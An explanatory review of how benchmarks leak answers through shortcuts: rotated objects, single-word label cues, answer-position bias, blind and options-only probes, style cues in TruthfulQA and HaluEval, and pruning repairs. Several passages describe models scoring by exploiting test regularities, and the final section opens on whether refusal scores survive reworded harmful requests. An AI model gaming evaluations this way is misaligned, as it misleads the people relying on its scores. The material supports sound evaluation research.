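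### Do newer point-cloud models still fail?

Lawrence and colleagues used small networks and were not aiming for record scores, so the drops they measured might not carry over to stronger models. ModelNet40 is usually converted to point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface like those a laser scanner records. Park and Park (2026), in *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization*, tested two widely used point-cloud models on it under arbitrary rotations. PointNet++ scored 12.5% and the more modern PointNeXt-S scored 16.0%. When the researchers used the correct labels to choose the best pose for each object, the scores were 86.1% and 92.0%. Those scores are upper limits, because using the label to choose the pose gives a model many chances to be right, but they show that pose accounts for most of the failures.

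Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) ran a larger comparison in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, released in November 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. They trained ten architectures published between 2017 and 2024, five of which handle rotation by design, on five datasets. Two of the datasets contain computer-designed objects, and the other three contain real products, rooms and buildings. The study used ten categories per dataset (seven for one) and left out objects such as bottles and vases, which look the same when rotated about a vertical axis. It measured accuracy under rotation only on ModelNet40, with 300 test objects.

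After a 120-degree turn about one axis, PointNet fell from 89% to 61%, DGCNN from 94% to 65%, and PointMLP from 93% to 87%. The five architectures designed to handle rotation lost at most about one point. These drops are much smaller than those in Park and Park, but the test was easier. It had ten categories instead of 40 and turned objects about a single axis, and the models had trained on turns of up to about 80 degrees about that axis. DGCNN's drop of nearly 30 points is still large for a turn only about 40 degrees beyond its training range.

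Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained the five ordinary architectures on full rotations around three axes and tested them every 10 degrees. Their accuracy became almost the same at every angle, including angles between those used in training. On average, it was still 3.7 to 10.4 points below that of the best architecture designed to handle rotation, even for unrotated objects. DGCNN's accuracy on clean, unrotated objects fell from 95.0% to 84.7%. This agrees with Lawrence and colleagues' finding that training with rotations lowers accuracy on ModelNet40.

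An early version of the angle test had only 30 objects, and the gap between architectures seemed to widen at particular angles. With 300 objects, those angles no longer stood out. The apparent pattern was sampling noise, which is easy to mistake for a real effect when a chart has 144 combinations of axis and angle.

A model designed to handle rotation can still be fragile to noise. RIConv++'s accuracy barely changes under rotation, but when Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the points at random, it scored about 30% at the highest noise level, while DGCNN scored 85%. Training on noisy, rotated and partly hidden objects, with a penalty for changing the internal representation, raised RIConv++'s score by 53 percentage points. A model's fragility to noise therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture.

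### Photographs

ObjectNet, a 2019 collection of photographs of household objects in deliberately varied poses, raised the same concern about ordinary images, because image classifiers of the time did much worse on it than on standard test photographs. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), however, reports that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of images or more were quite robust to unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka and Abbas (2024) still found people ahead of most vision-language models, which take both images and text, with Gemini 1.5 as the exception. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), models typically performed worse as the viewpoint moved away from the reference views.

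Recent work also tests whether models can reason about rotation, which is a different ability from recognizing a rotated object. In *RotBench* (2025), leading commercial models identified upright photographs almost perfectly and upside-down ones fairly well, but all the models had trouble telling a 90-degree turn from a 270-degree one. The paper suggests that models treat upright as the default because most of their training images were upright. A model that always answered "upright" would be correct on every upright photograph, so a high score on those alone is weak evidence that it can judge orientation.

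*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many models could read text in an image both before and after it was rotated 180 degrees, but could almost never predict the rotated text from the original image. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models correctly judged whether an object had rotated 84.2% of the time, but averaged 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks about how far it had rotated. Guessing gives 33.3% on those two tasks, and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Commercial models did better overall but showed the same pattern.

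## How can one test whether wording or answer options give the answer away?

Tests for language benchmarks use the answers because they cannot compare a set of questions with a randomly reworded copy. They check whether part of an item predicts the answer when that part alone should not be enough to determine it. The simplest part to check is a single word.

### Testing one word at a time

Each example in SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, is a pair of sentences, and a model has to decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The three labels are about equally common. Because the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a single word from either one should not help a model predict it.

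Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use this as a null hypothesis. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences come with a given label, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected from an uninformative word, here 1/3. The denominator is the standard error of the share, so z is the number of standard errors between the word and an even split.

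Suppose a word occurs 400 times, 42% of them with the label "contradiction". Its z is 0.087/0.0236, or 3.7. A value that high arises by chance about once in 8,500 tries, which would be convincing for one word chosen in advance. But SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, so around three of them would reach that value by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues divide 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z to about 5, so the word no longer qualifies. If it occurred 1,600 times with the same 42%, z would be 7.4, well over the threshold.

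The share needed to flag a word therefore falls as the word becomes more common, from about 57% at 100 occurrences to 45% at 400, 39% at 1,600 and 36% at 10,000. Earlier audits ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on the share. That ranking finds words like "nobody", which nearly always appears in contradiction examples, but it misses common words that are only slightly associated with one label. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" are "for" and "to".

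Models learn these slight associations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. The model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. Real inputs are pairs of sentences, so this doesn't show how much these words affect the model's predictions in ordinary use.

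The test treats each occurrence of a word as independent, but occurrences in the same item always share a label. The normal approximation behind z is also inaccurate for rare words at such an extreme threshold, so an exact binomial calculation is safer for them.

### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

Many of these leanings come from people's habits when they write items. Gardner and colleagues model this for a task with two labels. Suppose that "amazing" ought to be equally common in positive and negative examples. A writer thinks of an example at random. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Out of every 100 examples with the word that come to mind, the writer keeps all 50 positive ones and 50(1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then

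p(y|x) = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

where x is the presence of the word and y is the positive label. With no discarding the share is 1/2. It is 2/3 if the writer discards half of the unwelcome examples, and 1 if the writer discards them all. Nobody supposes that writers literally work this way, but the formula describes the outcome of many kinds of bias.

The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more from the same writers does not reduce the bias. It only brings the observed share closer to 1/(2 − r) and makes the bias easier to detect. The test's expected z is √n × r/(2 − r). If a writer discards only one unwelcome example in ten, the share is 52.6%, and the expected z reaches the threshold of 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. A small dataset with few flagged words may therefore be just as biased as a large one with many.

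Adding writers with different habits helps because their biases partly cancel, but habits that come from shared instructions or a shared culture remain. Another remedy is to edit existing items, and in theory the edits should change the label about half the time. Gardner and colleagues checked two sets of edited items. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost every word in the edited questions was associated with a label no more than expected by chance. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words associated with one label as the originals. This makes sense because when an edit flips the label but keeps most of the words, a word that was associated with positive reviews becomes associated with negative ones.

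### Is every predictive word a flaw?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They count even the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews, because a competent reader knows the word can be negated or used sarcastically.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats different kinds of words alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 60% of pizza reviews are positive and 60% of sushi reviews are negative. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, and with enough data both fail the z-test. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. In Eisenstein's terms, both words are informative, but the label is invariant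 only to the first. A model that relies on "pizza" will make errors on reviews by people with other tastes, whereas a model that relies on "amazing" would do equally badly only if the word changed its meaning.

A word can also pass the test even though it affects a review's meaning. If half of all reviews, good and bad, contain a negation ("wasn't delicious", "wasn't disappointing"), then "delicious" is equally common in positive and negative reviews and passes, yet replacing it reverses the meaning of any review it appears in. All the words in Eisenstein's toy grammar pass only when negation is balanced this exactly, which would hardly ever happen in real reviews. A word must therefore fail the z-test to be spuriously correlated in the causal sense, but failing is not enough, and someone who knows the task has to judge each case.

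Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, criticize balancing as a remedy. In a training set of four phrases, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, every word is balanced because it appears once with each label. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove that cue, but each phrase here is just one pair, so nothing would be left to distinguish positive from negative. They also argue that some of these correlations are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume they are.

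Much of this disagreement is about what the data are for. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews correctly, but consider it a distraction when the claim is that a model understands how language expresses sentiment. Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with training data, where balancing deprives a model of knowledge. Balancing an evaluation set has a different drawback, because if half the reviews contain negations, they no longer resemble the reviews people write. An auditor can reasonably use the z-test to draw up a shortlist of words, then consider whether replacing each one would change the correct answer.

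### The position of the correct option

Option letters don't have this problem, because a correct answer has no reason to be B rather than D. The chi-square test from the mug example applies directly, and with four positions the 5% threshold is again 7.815.

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) ran this test on questions that ten language models wrote about five school subjects. All ten models placed the correct answer unevenly, and nearly all put it in position D too rarely. The statistic ranged from 51.7 for Mistral-7B to 507.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. The evidence is sometimes weaker within single subjects. Mistral-7B's statistic was 2.63 (p = 0.45) for chemistry and 7.11 (p = 0.07) for biology. But the model was clearly uneven in mathematics and history, so these two results do not show that its answer placement is harmless.

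An uneven answer key rewards a model that favors the same letters. When GPT-4o wrote the questions for *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), it put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time. Anyone who always chose the more common of those two letters would score at least 40%, compared with 25% for guessing at random. The project scored every question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark about antibodies, balances its answer key and reports accuracy separately for each correct letter, which would reveal a model that favors one.

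In Vietnam's national exam, some questions contain four statements to mark true or false, which makes 16 possible answer patterns. According to *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), the most common pattern is correct for 14.5% of these questions, while a balanced key would give each pattern 6.25%. A candidate could exploit this without reading anything. But comparing 14.5% with 6.25% overstates the evidence that the key is biased, because the most common of 16 patterns exceeds the average even in a random key. With 80 questions, it would typically reach about 11%. A randomization test accounts for this by generating many random keys of the same length and recording the largest share in each.

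### Leaving out part of the item

Answers can also depend on combinations of words that no one has thought to count. A partial-input probe tests for them by giving a model only part of each item, such as the options without the question. If the model still predicts the label, the missing part was unnecessary.

The best-known example comes from language inference, where the second sentence of each pair is called the hypothesis. In 2018, two groups of researchers trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone and predicted the label much more accurately than always guessing the most common label would. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left traces of the intended label, including words like "nobody". Wrong answers in truthfulness and hallucination benchmarks can carry similar traces, whether people wrote them, as in TruthfulQA, or a language model generated them, as in HaluEval.

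A probe that withholds part of each item cannot detect a cue that depends on how that part relates to the rest. For example, a model given only the answer options cannot use the fact that the correct option repeats a phrase from the question.

The result is also harder to interpret with today's language models. In 2018, a simple classifier could use only what it had learned from the dataset. A modern model may answer without the image because it uses a pattern in the benchmark or because it learned the fact during earlier training, and prompting alone cannot distinguish the two.

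### The Test-set Stress-Test

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates them by measuring how much a model improves when it trains on the benchmark itself. The paper's Test-set Stress-Test, for benchmarks that are supposed to require images or video, works as follows.

1. Split the questions at random into five groups, or folds, for cross-validation.
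2. Take a language model that cannot see images (they use Qwen2-7B) and fine-tune it on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Score it on the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice question the score is the probability it gives to the correct option, and for a numerical question it is a measure of how close the answer comes.
4. Do the same for the other four folds, then average over all questions.
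5. Subtract the score of the same model without the fine-tuning.

The subtraction removes the contribution of the model's earlier training, leaving the gain from learning how this particular benchmark tends to be answered. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one high-end GPU for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
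| VSI-Bench | Sizes, distances and layouts in videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counts, positions and depth in pictures | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | General video understanding | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | A control, selected to require images | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

(Gains are calculated from unrounded scores.) The two benchmarks with large gains both generate their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Gardner and colleagues' test, with p₀ = 1/2, gives z = 7.0 for books.

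Comparing MMStar with VSI-Bench shows what the training step adds. MMStar already excludes questions that language models could answer blind, meaning without the image. The untrained model scores 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would look equally safe on an ordinary blind test. Training raises these scores by 5.4 and 13.6 points, respectively.

The control, a benchmark selected to require images, still shows a gain of 5.4 points, so the 4.1 points on VideoMME are not much cause for concern. The figures also depend on details of the method. On CV-Bench the gain varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs. On MMMU it was −0.7 when Brown and colleagues scored the probability of the correct option, but +5.4 when they counted how often the model's first choice was right. VSI-Bench's gain is more stable, falling only to 17.0 when all the questions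 about one room stay in the same fold.

Developers can benefit from such patterns without having the test answers. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then fine-tuned a video model on them. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

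### Why GPT-4o can answer MMMU without the images

GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. Its blind scores were lower on VideoMME (46.6%), CV-Bench (44.8%) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (34.0%). GPT-4o probably did better on MMMU because it knew enough about medicine, art or engineering to answer from the text. It was not trained on MMMU's answers as part of the test, and Qwen2-7B, which was trained on four-fifths of them, learned little that helped it answer the rest. If the right answers shared a position, a length or a turn of phrase, that training should have helped. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model, whereas on VSI-Bench they stay flat.

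A stronger probe than Qwen2-7B might find patterns that it missed, so a gain near zero is only a lower bound on how much such patterns give away. The comparison also cannot distinguish knowledge of medicine from memory of the MMMU questions, which would be contamination. Whatever its cause, the 52.3% is a problem for anyone who uses MMMU to measure vision. The cause matters mainly for choosing a fix. If general knowledge is enough to answer a question, the question needs to depend more on its image, and rebalancing the answer key will not achieve that.

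Some cues are both knowledge about the world and patterns in the test set. VSI-Bench asks for the longest dimension of household objects, and its dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. A model that has learned how large dishwashers usually are can answer without measuring anything in the video. Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut, regardless of its origin.

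### What probes find across many benchmarks

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind so far, covering 115 video benchmarks. It sampled up to 300 questions from each and gave probes more information in stages. A benchmark "breaks" at the first stage where some probe scores within five percentage points of a reference model that sees the video. Thirty-five benchmarks broke before any probe had seen a frame. Of these, 17 broke when the probes had only the answer options or the most common answer position, another 13 when they also saw the questions, and the last five when they could also learn from the other items.

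The share was 34% for benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, compared with 19% for older ones. Song and colleagues suggest that newer benchmarks are easier to attack because language models helped to write them. That is plausible, but the sample includes only 26 older benchmarks, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

A benchmark can also fail because it is too hard. If the reference model does little better than guessing, a probe that guesses will score close to it. On VAU-Bench, a model scored 96.0% without the video and 94.4% with 32 frames. On HourVideo, which uses hour-long recordings, the scores were 22.7% and 24.0%, and guessing gives 20%. Song and colleagues compared the answers with and without video using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. Neither benchmark showed a significant difference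 (p = 0.42 and 0.65). VAU-Bench's text already contains the answer, while on HourVideo the model could not find it either way. An auditor therefore needs the two scores and the guessing rate as well as the difference.

### Working out the missing question

Results are also harder to interpret when the model used as a probe reasons step by step. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

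The researchers then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. Some showed crude tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, the models ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where it then chose the correct answer, but in only 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed several consistency checks. If the traces are roughly accurate, a high score from the options alone partly reflects the knowledge the benchmark was meant to measure.

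The toolkit *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction by having three models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It flags an item only if the majority answer is correct and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. The best automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, compared with 64% for always answering "not flawed". This level of agreement is good enough to choose items for a person to review, but probably not to delete them automatically.

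### Removing questions and rewriting them

Brown and colleagues also tried to repair VSI-Bench. For each type of question, they wrote filters that removed items whose answers were easy to predict from statistics such as the usual size of an object. On the resulting VSI-Bench-Debiased, their fine-tuned video model scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, so more of the remaining score depends on the video.

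Removing many questions can change a score no matter which ones are removed, so Brown and colleagues also removed the same number at random, ten times. The gap stayed at 12.4 on average, which means the widening came from the choice of questions. An automated version of the pruning widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to remove, pruning changed the gap no more than random removal did.

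The benefit was uneven across the seven models tested. The gap widened by more than four points only for the two models with the highest blind scores, and it narrowed slightly for one. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%, which makes error bars nearly 50% wider. They also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. For this reason, Brown and colleagues released the pruned set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement. They have not repeated the stress test on it, and removing questions can create new patterns among those that remain.

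There is also no single correct set of questions to remove. Brown and colleagues compared the language-model probe with a simpler one that uses hand-made features, such as an object's average size. Of the 1,132 questions that at least one probe selected for removal, both selected only 68. The overlap is small partly because the probes used different ranking scores and removed different numbers of questions.

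Rewriting a question keeps it in the set. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a question asking which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model saw only these options. It chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. But rewriting can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test, added wrong options written by language models. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found that this left some questions with implausible options and others with more than one correct answer.

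## Can truthfulness and hallucination benchmarks be passed without reading the question?

Since January 2025, researchers have audited and repaired the TruthfulQA benchmark several times, and a later audit found new regularities in the repaired version. TruthfulQA's creators released it in 2021 to measure whether language models repeat popular falsehoods, such as the belief that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. They designed its 817 questions, which span 38 categories, mainly for free-form answers, but many researchers use a multiple-choice version with one correct option and several wrong ones.

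### Two rules that work on the options alone

In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja published an analysis of 256 of the multiple-choice items. They found two rules of thumb that often identify the correct option without using the question.

One rule eliminates any option that would make another option true. For example, a question about turning water into wine has an option saying that Jesus did it and another saying that it is possible. If the first were correct, the second would be too, and only one can be. The other rule picks the odd one out. If five options describe things that happen to people who stare at their reflection in a lake, and the sixth says nothing happens, the sixth is correct.

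Guessing at random would score 22.4% on these items. Always picking the odd one out would score 73%. Applying whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guessing among those, would in theory score 79.6%, close to the best published result at the time (80.8%). Turner and Kurzeja note that the 79.6% may be slightly too high because of a logical error in labeling the items. When they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules without the questions, it scored 66.6%, above the 60% that GPT-4 scored with the questions at its release.

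### The two-option version

In response, TruthfulQA added a version with only two options per question, which makes both rules useless. Each wrong option was chosen by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length.

The benchmark's creators also checked whether models had been using the shortcuts. If the extra options had helped models narrow down the answer, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all of them scored higher on the new one. The creators concluded that models were probably not exploiting the shortcuts to a significant extent, at least when prompted without worked examples.

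This is good evidence against heavy use of the rules but weaker evidence against occasional use. A model that knows 60% of the answers and applies both rules perfectly to the rest would score about 92% on the old version and 80% on the new one, so the comparison would reveal its use of the rules. If it used the rules on only a third of the questions it didn't know and guessed on the others, it would score about 77% on the old version, and the comparison would not detect the rule use.

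Whether a model can use the shortcuts also depends on the scoring method. The original code computed the probability of each option separately, so a model could not compare the options. The shortcuts became available when other researchers started putting all the options in one prompt.

Some later work switched to the new version because of the audit. *Truth Neurons* (2025), a study of how language models represent truthfulness, cites the 79.6% figure as its reason for switching.

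### Style without knowledge

The new version can also be solved without the questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer given only the two options. It was right on 83% of the pairs held out from training.

Some of that success may come from knowledge, as with other partial-input probes. A language model can reject "You grow watermelons in your stomach" without seeing the question. When Balepur and colleagues ran their BenchMarker toolkit on TruthfulQA, models often chose correctly from the options alone (also 83%, by coincidence). The toolkit flagged only 6% of items, because the models had usually guessed the question too. The 6% probably understates the problem, because TruthfulQA's options often restate the question, and a model could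 easily guess the question and still choose an answer by its style.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided this difficulty by using a classifier that knows nothing about the world. It receives six numbers for each answer:

- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedging words, such as "probably"
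- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and converts the total into a probability that the answer is true. Namjoo and colleagues applied it to the 790 questions that have a two-option version, using five-fold cross-validation and keeping both answers to each question in the same fold. It labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. In a randomization test, they swapped the "true" and "false" labels at random within pairs and got an average AUROC of 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The real value is about 13 standard deviations above that average.

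Most of the signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, which gives z = 7.8 in the single-word test of Gardner and colleagues. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592.

Negation is often the right response to a myth, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, nothing happens to people who stare at their reflection in a lake. The regularity comes from the choice of questions, and whether it is a flaw depends on what the score is used to claim. A model that denied every surprising statement would do well on TruthfulQA, and probably on the free-form version too. Its score would fairly measure its resistance to popular myths, but would be little evidence of its truthfulness when the surprising statement is correct.

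### Hallucination benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six-feature test on 13 other benchmarks. The highest scores were on two that measure whether models can detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

| Benchmark | Text given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and hallucinated answers to general questions | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Correct and hallucinated answers to medical questions | 0.821 |
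| TruthfulQA, two options | True and false answers | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence of each pair | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Second sentence of each pair | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Claims to check against evidence | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions without the passage | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Proposed solutions to everyday physical tasks | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja had already found that labeling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the same task. A single length threshold also scored 82.6% on HaluEval's dialogues and 67.4% on its summaries. MedHallu's cues are more varied, since word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features.

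The link between length and hallucination may extend beyond these datasets. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers also tend to be longer when models write freely, though another language model supplied the labels. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which analyzes 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. A detector that uses length could therefore be somewhat useful in practice, but it would miss short false answers, and its score on HaluEval greatly overstates how well it would work elsewhere.

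*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows how large the overstatement can be. Its detector, which uses a language model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.96 on the answers supplied by HaluEval but 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The supplied answers' style may not explain the whole drop, because errors in a model's own answers may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

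Benchmarks that reuse old items also reproduce the regularities in those items. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treated another benchmark, HaluBench, as a cleaner test, and their detector scored 0.91 on it. But according to Namjoo and colleagues, 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test items are word-for-word copies from HaluEval QA. The six-feature classifier scores 0.971 on those items, so length may also explain much of the detector's 0.91.

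### Removing the pairs that give the answer away

Namjoo and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Audit-Prune, to repair TruthfulQA. It removes pairs until the six features reveal little about which answer is true.

1. Choose a maximum acceptable AUROC. They used 0.53.
2. Fit the six-feature classifier to all the pairs and compute its cross-validated AUROC.
3. Give each pair a score for how much it reinforces the pattern in the dataset as a whole.
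4. Remove the pair with the highest score, then refit the classifier and recompute the scores and the AUROC.
5. Repeat step 4 until the AUROC is at or below the maximum.
6. Go through the removed pairs and put back each one that keeps the AUROC at or below the maximum. Stop when a complete pass restores none.

The score in step 3 is

b = Σ |β| × |Δz|, summed over the features where the pair leans the same way as the dataset

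where β is the classifier's weight for a feature and Δz is the difference between the pair's true and false answers, in standard deviations. Suppose true answers generally have more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words. If a pair's true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than its false one but fewer words, its score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The word count adds nothing because it goes against the general pattern.

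On TruthfulQA, the algorithm removed 403 pairs and put back 89, leaving 476 of the original 790. The AUROC on these is 0.528 and the accuracy is 52.2%. Refitting after each removal was necessary to get the AUROC this low, because removing pairs in a fixed order never got it below 0.583.

The low AUROC doesn't show that the remaining pairs are free of cues, because the algorithm selected them to make that number small. The selection also changed the mix of topics. The cleaned set keeps 78 of the 100 "Misconceptions" questions but only 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics.

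Cleaning changed the ranking of models only a little. For 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the cleaned and full sets was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Removing any 314 pairs would cause some change, so Namjoo and colleagues also drew 50 random subsets of the same size, 476 pairs. Their average correlation with the full set was 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. The ranking may have been stable because the models did not rely on style, or because they all relied on it to a similar degree.

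Chandak and colleagues instead recommend removing the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer.

### Exploitable or exploited?

These probes show that some method could score well on a benchmark by using a regularity, but they don't show that a particular model did so. A model that knows watermelon seeds pass through the body would choose the same answer as one that counts negations. Telling the two apart requires items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

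In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on words and word pairs from 19 benchmarks, then compared language models' accuracy on the items these classifiers got right and wrong. Some models did better on the items the classifiers got right, but the pattern was inconsistent, and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive. Models can also show such a gap without using a shortcut if the items with helpful cues happen to be easier.

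Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, used 820 questions drawn from six commonsense benchmarks. Each pair of options appears with two different questions that have different correct answers, so a model that ignored the question could do no better than chance. The ranking of 12 models hardly changed from the original questions, so none of them seems to rank where it does because of the options alone. As with the cleaned TruthfulQA, however, a stable ranking can't rule out a shortcut that all the models use equally.

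Namjoo and colleagues reversed the cues. They had a language model write 131 pairs of answers about common misconceptions in which the false answer opens with a negation, hedges and is longer, while the true answer is a short, plain assertion. A classifier that relies on style should then do worse than chance. For comparison, they made 131 pairs about neutral facts with no instructions to favor or avoid any style. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a different language model's internal representation of the answers. The table gives the accuracy of four of them.

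| Language model behind the classifier | Reversed cues, trained on all 790 pairs | Reversed cues, trained on 476 cleaned pairs | Natural style, trained on all 790 | Natural style, trained on 476 cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

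The 26.7% for Llama is strong evidence of exploitation. Guessing would almost never score that low on 131 pairs, so the classifier must have systematically favored the false answers. Training on the cleaned pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%, while training on random sets of 476 pairs gave an average of 24.2%, so the improvement depended on which pairs were removed. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs, and none changed significantly on the natural ones. Still, 45.0% is no better than guessing, so cleaning stopped the Llama classifier from favoring false answers but did not enable it to recognize true ones.

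These results show that a classifier trained on TruthfulQA can learn to use style as a substitute for truth, which matters to anyone who trains on the dataset. They don't show that a chat model uses the same cues when someone simply asks it the questions. To test that, a researcher could write each true and false answer in both styles and prompt the model with the cues on the true answer, then with the cues on the false one. The facts would stay the same, so a consistent difference in accuracy would measure the effect of style. The wording would need care, because false answers with several negations can be hard to understand. One of the reversed pairs has a false answer beginning "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards", which a model might get wrong by misreading the sentence.

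## Does a refusal score hold when harmful requests are worded differently?

A refusal benchmark is a list of harmful requests, and the score is usually the share that a model refuses. The right response to every item is the same, so looking for words that predict the answer doesn't help. The score can still mislead if the requests are all worded alike, because people often take it to mean that the model refuses such requests however a user phrases them.

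### Why the requests sound alike

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 public safety datasets. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 18% came from templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills in. Language models wrote the entire dataset in 21% of those released since 2023.

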